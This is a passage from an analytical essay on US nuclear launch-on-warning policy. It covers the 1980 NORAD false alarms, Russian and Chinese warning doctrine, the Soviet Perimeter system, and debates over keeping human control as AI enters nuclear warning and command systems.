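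They also tested two remedies. If both countries lowered their alert levels half the time, the risk fell by about half, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that a country at lowered alert would not fire. Keeping submarines far from the other side's coast reduced the median from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries did it, and to 0.5 percent if only one did. Missiles would take longer to arrive, so officers could resolve more alarms before leaders had to decide. This supports UCS's concern about time, though it points to a different remedy.

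In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French security analyst Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and that no incident had come very close to nuclear use. Analysts at Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded instead that the world had been lucky and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

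Both views are consistent with the fact that every alarm ended safely, so the choice between them depends on the details of each incident. The 1979 alarm supports Tertrais's view, because officers checked the warning against other sensors and dismissed it in about six minutes. Petrov's case is weaker evidence for Chatham House's view than his reputation suggests, because he had no authority over missiles. The Moorestown alarm is harder for Tertrais to explain, because no safeguard caught the error before the predicted impact.

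### The government's defenses

Officials mainly objected that if missiles were taken off alert, a crisis could start a race to put them back on. Each side would want to finish first, and one might see a chance to strike while the other was unready. The U.S. Department of Defense repeated a version of this argument in 2022, warning that lower alert levels could increase an adversary's incentive to attack or to raise its own readiness as a threat.

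UCS replied that there would be no race if the United States gave up launch on warning, because it would then have no reason to restore the alert. This argument holds only if presidents keep to the policy under pressure. They could reverse safing within days, and Russia might expect them to, so UCS's claim that a race "could not occur" is too strong. UCS's better reply was that even if a race began, the submarines would prevent either side from carrying out a successful first strike. UCS also noted that the problem already exists, since the United States plans to arm and disperse its bombers in a crisis, and Russia would notice.

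Defenders of launch on warning also argue that a president should have every option. UCS answered that an option whose risks exceed its benefits should not exist. It quoted General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, who told the Senate that the pressure to launch quickly "severely hobbles presidential decision making." Wright added that arms control often consists of giving up dangerous options, as when Washington and Moscow eliminated their shorter-range land-based missiles. But his examples were international agreements, and UCS was asking the United States to act alone.

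The government also said publicly in 2015 that launch under attack would require confirmation from multiple independent sensors and a judgment about the attacker's intent. UCS objected that nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until something explodes. The 1979 alarm supports the government on this point because the cross-check worked quickly. But a cross-check cannot show that a real launch is harmless, and systems that appear independent may share a hidden weakness, as SAC's telephone lines did in 1961.

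The 2022 review adds that in "the most plausible scenarios" a president would have time for full deliberation. That is reassuring about most crises, but launch on warning exists for the less plausible case of a massive surprise attack, which would leave very little time. The review also notes that the United States aims its missiles at the open ocean day to day. This would limit the harm from an accidental launch, but not from a deliberate order based on a false warning, which would presumably specify real targets.

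Some analysts feared that allies would lose confidence in American protection if the United States took its missiles off alert. UCS replied that allies care whether the United States would retaliate for them, not how quickly, and reported broad support in Japan for the change. The evidence for that support came largely from UCS's own discussions with Japanese officials, but its argument about retaliation holds without that evidence.

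*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* raises a broader difficulty. Reducing the risk that any use of nuclear weapons will escalate could weaken deterrence, which may depend on that risk. This is a poor defense of launch on warning, because a country that could suffer a mistaken strike even if it attacks no one gains no extra reason for restraint.

### Launch policy since the campaign

As a candidate, Barack Obama pledged to take missiles off hair-trigger alert, but his 2010 policy review kept them on it. Wright presumed that the Pentagon had advised this. UCS urged Obama to reconsider in 2015 and 2016, but the missiles were still on alert when he left office.

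Taking land-based missiles off alert is now legally harder. In 2015, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* said that safing them required only a president's order. Congress has since used its annual defense acts to block cuts to the missile force. The act signed on December 18, 2025 makes a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles permanent law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The act also includes a House provision restricting the use of funds to lower the missiles' alert level, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The House Armed Services Committee had described that restriction as covering fiscal 2026 money, so it may be less durable than the 400-missile minimum. Neither limit appears to stop a president from removing launch on warning from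 the war plans, which is the more important half of UCS's proposal.

The 2022 review is the latest formal one. The Trump administration chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, and officials previewed a shift toward limited, regional nuclear options in August. They reportedly also want to put less emphasis on "damage limitation," the requirement to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. Dropping it could ease the pressure on other countries to fire on warning, even if American missiles stayed on alert. The association also warned that more regional options would raise the risk of nuclear war.

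Russia has moved further from the Soviet practice that Podvig described. Its published June 2020 doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could justify nuclear use. The November 2024 revision kept this condition and added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. These conditions permit a nuclear response but do not require one, and the military's actual plans may differ from published doctrine. But the conditions make it harder to assume that Russia would wait for explosions.

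China has moved in the direction UCS feared. In 2016, UCS wrote that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles but that its military had begun to argue for an alert force and a warning system. In its December 2025 report on China, the Pentagon judged that China had "probably made progress" in 2024 toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability similar to launch on warning (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). According to a summary by Andrew Erickson (2025), a scholar of the Chinese military, China's satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos.

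UCS had hoped that an American decision to end high alert would strengthen the Chinese opponents of this change. The United States never made that decision, so nobody can say whether it would have. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that China's leaders have long shaped their nuclear force around whichever country they consider the main adversary, which fits UCS's belief that American policy influences China's decisions. But UCS itself traced the Chinese military's worries to American missile defenses and accurate weapons, which safing would not have removed.

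UCS also warned that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new, as the Greenland radar was in 1960 and the Soviet satellites were in 1983. If the Pentagon is right, China is introducing its own warning system while preparing to launch missiles in response to its warnings.

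## Machines and human judgment in warning systems, from 1980 to today

The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that the judgment of the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, was the strongest of the few safety links during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and that the alarm "could have ended very differently" with someone else on duty. This is too strong a claim for 1983, given Petrov's place in the chain of command, but the general point supports two conclusions. People should stay involved in the decision if their doubts can stop a machine's mistake. If the outcome depends on who is on duty, governments should reduce that dependence.

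A government can act on the first conclusion and ignore the second by requiring an officer or a president to approve each step but giving them only minutes to decide. UCS argued for the second when it campaigned to take missiles off alert. The American alarms of June 1980 show in unusual detail what people did when a warning computer was plainly wrong.

### June 3 and 6, 1980

NORAD sent a continuous message to the other command posts so that everyone could check that the circuits for attack warnings were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A communications device assembled it after the main computers had analyzed the sensor data. When a 46-cent chip in that device failed, it changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, and the command posts received reports of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

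The message format mattered as much as the chip, because a garbled test message could be mistaken for an attack warning only if the two shared a format. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because their own screens received data by another route and, according to Hart and Goldwater, they had no display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else.

The fault first appeared on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the one at the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds and nobody raised an alert. False numbers appeared again six days later and lasted much longer. The table follows the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, which Podvig pieced together from sometimes conflicting records.

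| Time on June 3 (Washington) | False display | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
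| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having landed | Pentagon duty officer opened a display conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | Duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported no attack |
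| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference closed, then SAC ended its alert |

Officers had three good reasons to disbelieve the displays. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change in a pattern that fit an attack, and they differed between command posts. Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but the conference did not close until 32 minutes after the first false display.

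NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of June 6 the false data reappeared. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate center's showed 2,020. A program NORAD had installed to recognize a repeat of the error did not do so immediately, and SAC again had crews start their engines. This time the officers ended their conference in about four minutes without raising it to the second level, although SAC kept its own alert going until 17 minutes after the first display.

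The chip probably caused the false alarms, but it doesn't explain everything. Stray 2s explain the counts of 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles but, as Podvig pointed out, not the 6 missiles on June 6 or the 9,000 on May 28. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. Carter wrote an exclamation mark next to this, according to the National Security Archive.

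NORAD took the missile counts out of the routine message and gave its officers a display of what it was transmitting. It also added error-checking code and an alarm that sounded whenever a real attack message went out. The command centers opened a permanent voice line to override false computer indications faster, according to the Pentagon's summary in *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980). SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews.

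### Brown's assurance and Podvig's doubts

In his first memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown called the situation "very serious" and wrote that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but he trusted the safeguards to prevent any offensive action on false information. About a week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data.

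Brown offered those sentences as talking points for questions about the alarms, which may explain why they sound so certain. No evidence available in June 1980 could have shown that people would catch every false alert. By July he was warning Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert.

Hart and Goldwater broadly shared his confidence. They found that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because the "human part" of the system had correctly evaluated what the electronics got wrong. Podvig studied the same events and concluded that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything." Operators could see that the sensors were blank but still gave weight to a display of random numbers, because their procedures required them to respond to it.

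Podvig's best evidence is the decision to call a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The senators explained that the duty officer raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig considers far too generous. Whatever the officer intended, the higher conference set off further procedures, and an airborne command post took off after staff at the command posts had stopped believing in the attack.

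Brown and Podvig were partly answering different questions. Brown wanted to know whether people would do something irreversible, and on both days they did not. Crews can shut down engines after starting them, and many steps remain before bombers are sent to their targets. Podvig asked whether people gave the evidence its proper weight, which they were slow to do. His criticism fits the later conference better than SAC's first order, though. The duty officer at SAC had standing instructions to alert the crews on any indication, a rule a machine could have carried out, so he had little judgment to exercise.

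The June 1980 alarms were also an easy test of human judgment, because the false numbers were erratic, differed from screen to screen, and had no sensor data to support them. Sagan argued that the same fault could have had worse results if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if a crisis had made officials more nervous. We can't tell from these alarms how officers would have treated a steady, plausible count that appeared on every screen.

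Training officers to distrust the computer would not be enough. Hart and Goldwater worried that confusion over stray data could keep officers from recognizing a real attack that followed it, and asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario. Brown likewise wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one. Podvig doubted that "sound judgment" is an easy solution, because officers who have learned that an attack could come at any minute will judge the evidence with that in mind.

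One way to ease this dilemma is to make a quick answer less important. Days after the second alarm, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged the White House to pursue programs that would let the United States ride out a very large attack and respond when the president chose, instead of within the five or ten minutes that a NORAD warning allowed. He compared the existing war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. Odom wanted more flexible nuclear options and was not campaigning for disarmament, but he made this argument 35 years before UCS did.

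### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup system for delivering a launch order after an attack had wrecked the normal chain of command. Special rockets would carry the order and transmit it to missile silos, bypassing every command post in between.

In Podvig's description, a launch by the system, popularly called "Dead Hand," depended on the preliminary command, confirmed nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. In the fully automatic version, the order would have gone out as soon as these conditions were met, perhaps without anyone's approval. Popular accounts go further and describe a computer that could start a nuclear war by itself.

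Soviet documents show that officials discussed the automatic version in the 1980s. One idea was to switch it on during a period of threat and tell the adversary, which would presumably discourage an attack on the leadership. According to Podvig, the same documents show that the idea had too little support among Soviet leaders and the system never operated this way. Someone would still have had to assess the situation and decide. How much freedom that person had is unknown. The National Security Archive cautioned in 2012 that only Russian declassification could clarify Perimeter's history.

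New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* cites Perimeter as a counterexample to the idea that no government would accept automatic nuclear use. If Podvig has read the documents correctly, Perimeter is a weak counterexample, because Soviet leaders had the option of automatic launch and did not take it. A false radar alarm also could not have triggered Perimeter by itself, because the system required explosions. A backup that works after an attack may even make leaders less likely to act on a false alarm, because it gives them less reason to fire early.

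### Artificial intelligence and the limits of human control

UCS compiled its list before the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command and did not mention AI. Others have connected such incidents to AI, including Podvig, who reconstructed the June 1980 alarms to inform that debate.

Governments have mostly responded by promising human control. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. This was the first such policy among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, and Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

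The US-Chinese statement is narrower than the American policy because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. People made every important decision on June 3, 1980, so the response that night would have fully complied with the statement. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, called China's agreement a valuable first step that leaves much to do. New Paradigms Forum considered it "low-hanging fruit," since fully autonomous nuclear weapons were "not terribly likely" anyway. National leaders have obvious reasons to keep the power to decide, so the harder questions concern the information AI will give them.

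It is unclear how much nuclear operations already use AI. The head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in running nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission of analyzing large streams of data. Three months later Scharre and Depp wrote that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both statements can be true, because Strategic Command analyzes much besides missile warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* identifies warning sensors and tools that support decisions as the likely first uses of AI in nuclear operations.

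There is a reasonable case for using AI in warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also detect odd sensor readings that point to broken equipment, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. Such comparisons would extend an old method, since in 1980 American satellites already compared heat signatures with those of known Soviet missiles.

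Better software might reduce some of the false alarms on UCS's list. Computers mistook the moon for missiles in 1960 and sunlit clouds for missiles in 1983, and machine-learning models can be good at such distinctions when trained on enough examples. But the designers of the Greenland radar had never thought of the moon, so they would not have included it in the training examples. No one has recorded a massive nuclear attack either, so designers would have to rely on tests and simulations. In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles, and the difficulty was judging what the launches meant. Agahi acknowledges that such judgments depend on political and military context that AI systems may lack.

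As warnings become more accurate, people could also come to trust them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, and Kimball (2026) argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it. Suppose a system never misses an attack but falsely reports one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 percent of the system's warnings will be false. If false alarms were ten times rarer, one would occur only about every 270 years, but about 91 percent of warnings would still be false.

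These figures are only illustrative, and in a severe crisis the chance of a real attack could be high enough to reverse the balance. But they show why a good record can mislead. Hardly any officer would ever see the better system fail, so experience would give them little reason to doubt it. Soviet officers had plenty of reason to doubt their equipment because it failed often.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.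 The story comes from unnamed sources and involves no missile warning, but it is closer to current worries than anything on UCS's list because people were supervising the model and the false report still went out.

Problems like this are why many arms control groups now say that a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, said so in nearly those words (NTI, 2025), because AI and other new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, judged language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, which weakens his criticism that they are brittle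 more than his criticism that they are opaque. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

The June 1980 alarms are an imperfect guide to the use of learned models in warning systems, because they came from a broken chip and a poor message format. Engineers could switch to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and then redesign the message. An error in a learned model may have no single faulty part to replace. It may also be harder to notice, since a model can give a coherent but wrong assessment, while the chip produced gibberish. But a competent model with access to the sensor data might have rejected a report of 2,020 missiles that no satellite had detected, though a simple programmed rule could have done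 that too.

Podvig thinks the difference between AI and older computers may be one of degree, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. The network's design helped in 1980 because SAC could call NORAD, whose screens received data by a separate route. Podvig argues that the call might not have settled whether the warning was real if both centers had relied on the same AI assessment and neither had known how the system produced it.

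Proposals that go beyond keeping a human in the loop therefore tend to address the whole system. Isabelle Williams, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls for regular independent reviews of how nuclear systems could fail, including the parts where AI shapes what leaders believe. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants warning algorithms kept physically disconnected from launch authority. He also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which is close to what UCS wanted before AI became part of the debate. Disconnecting the algorithms would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but it would not give a misled president more time, as giving up those plans would.

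Governments have not agreed on what human control requires in practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi agreed, at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how it will work.
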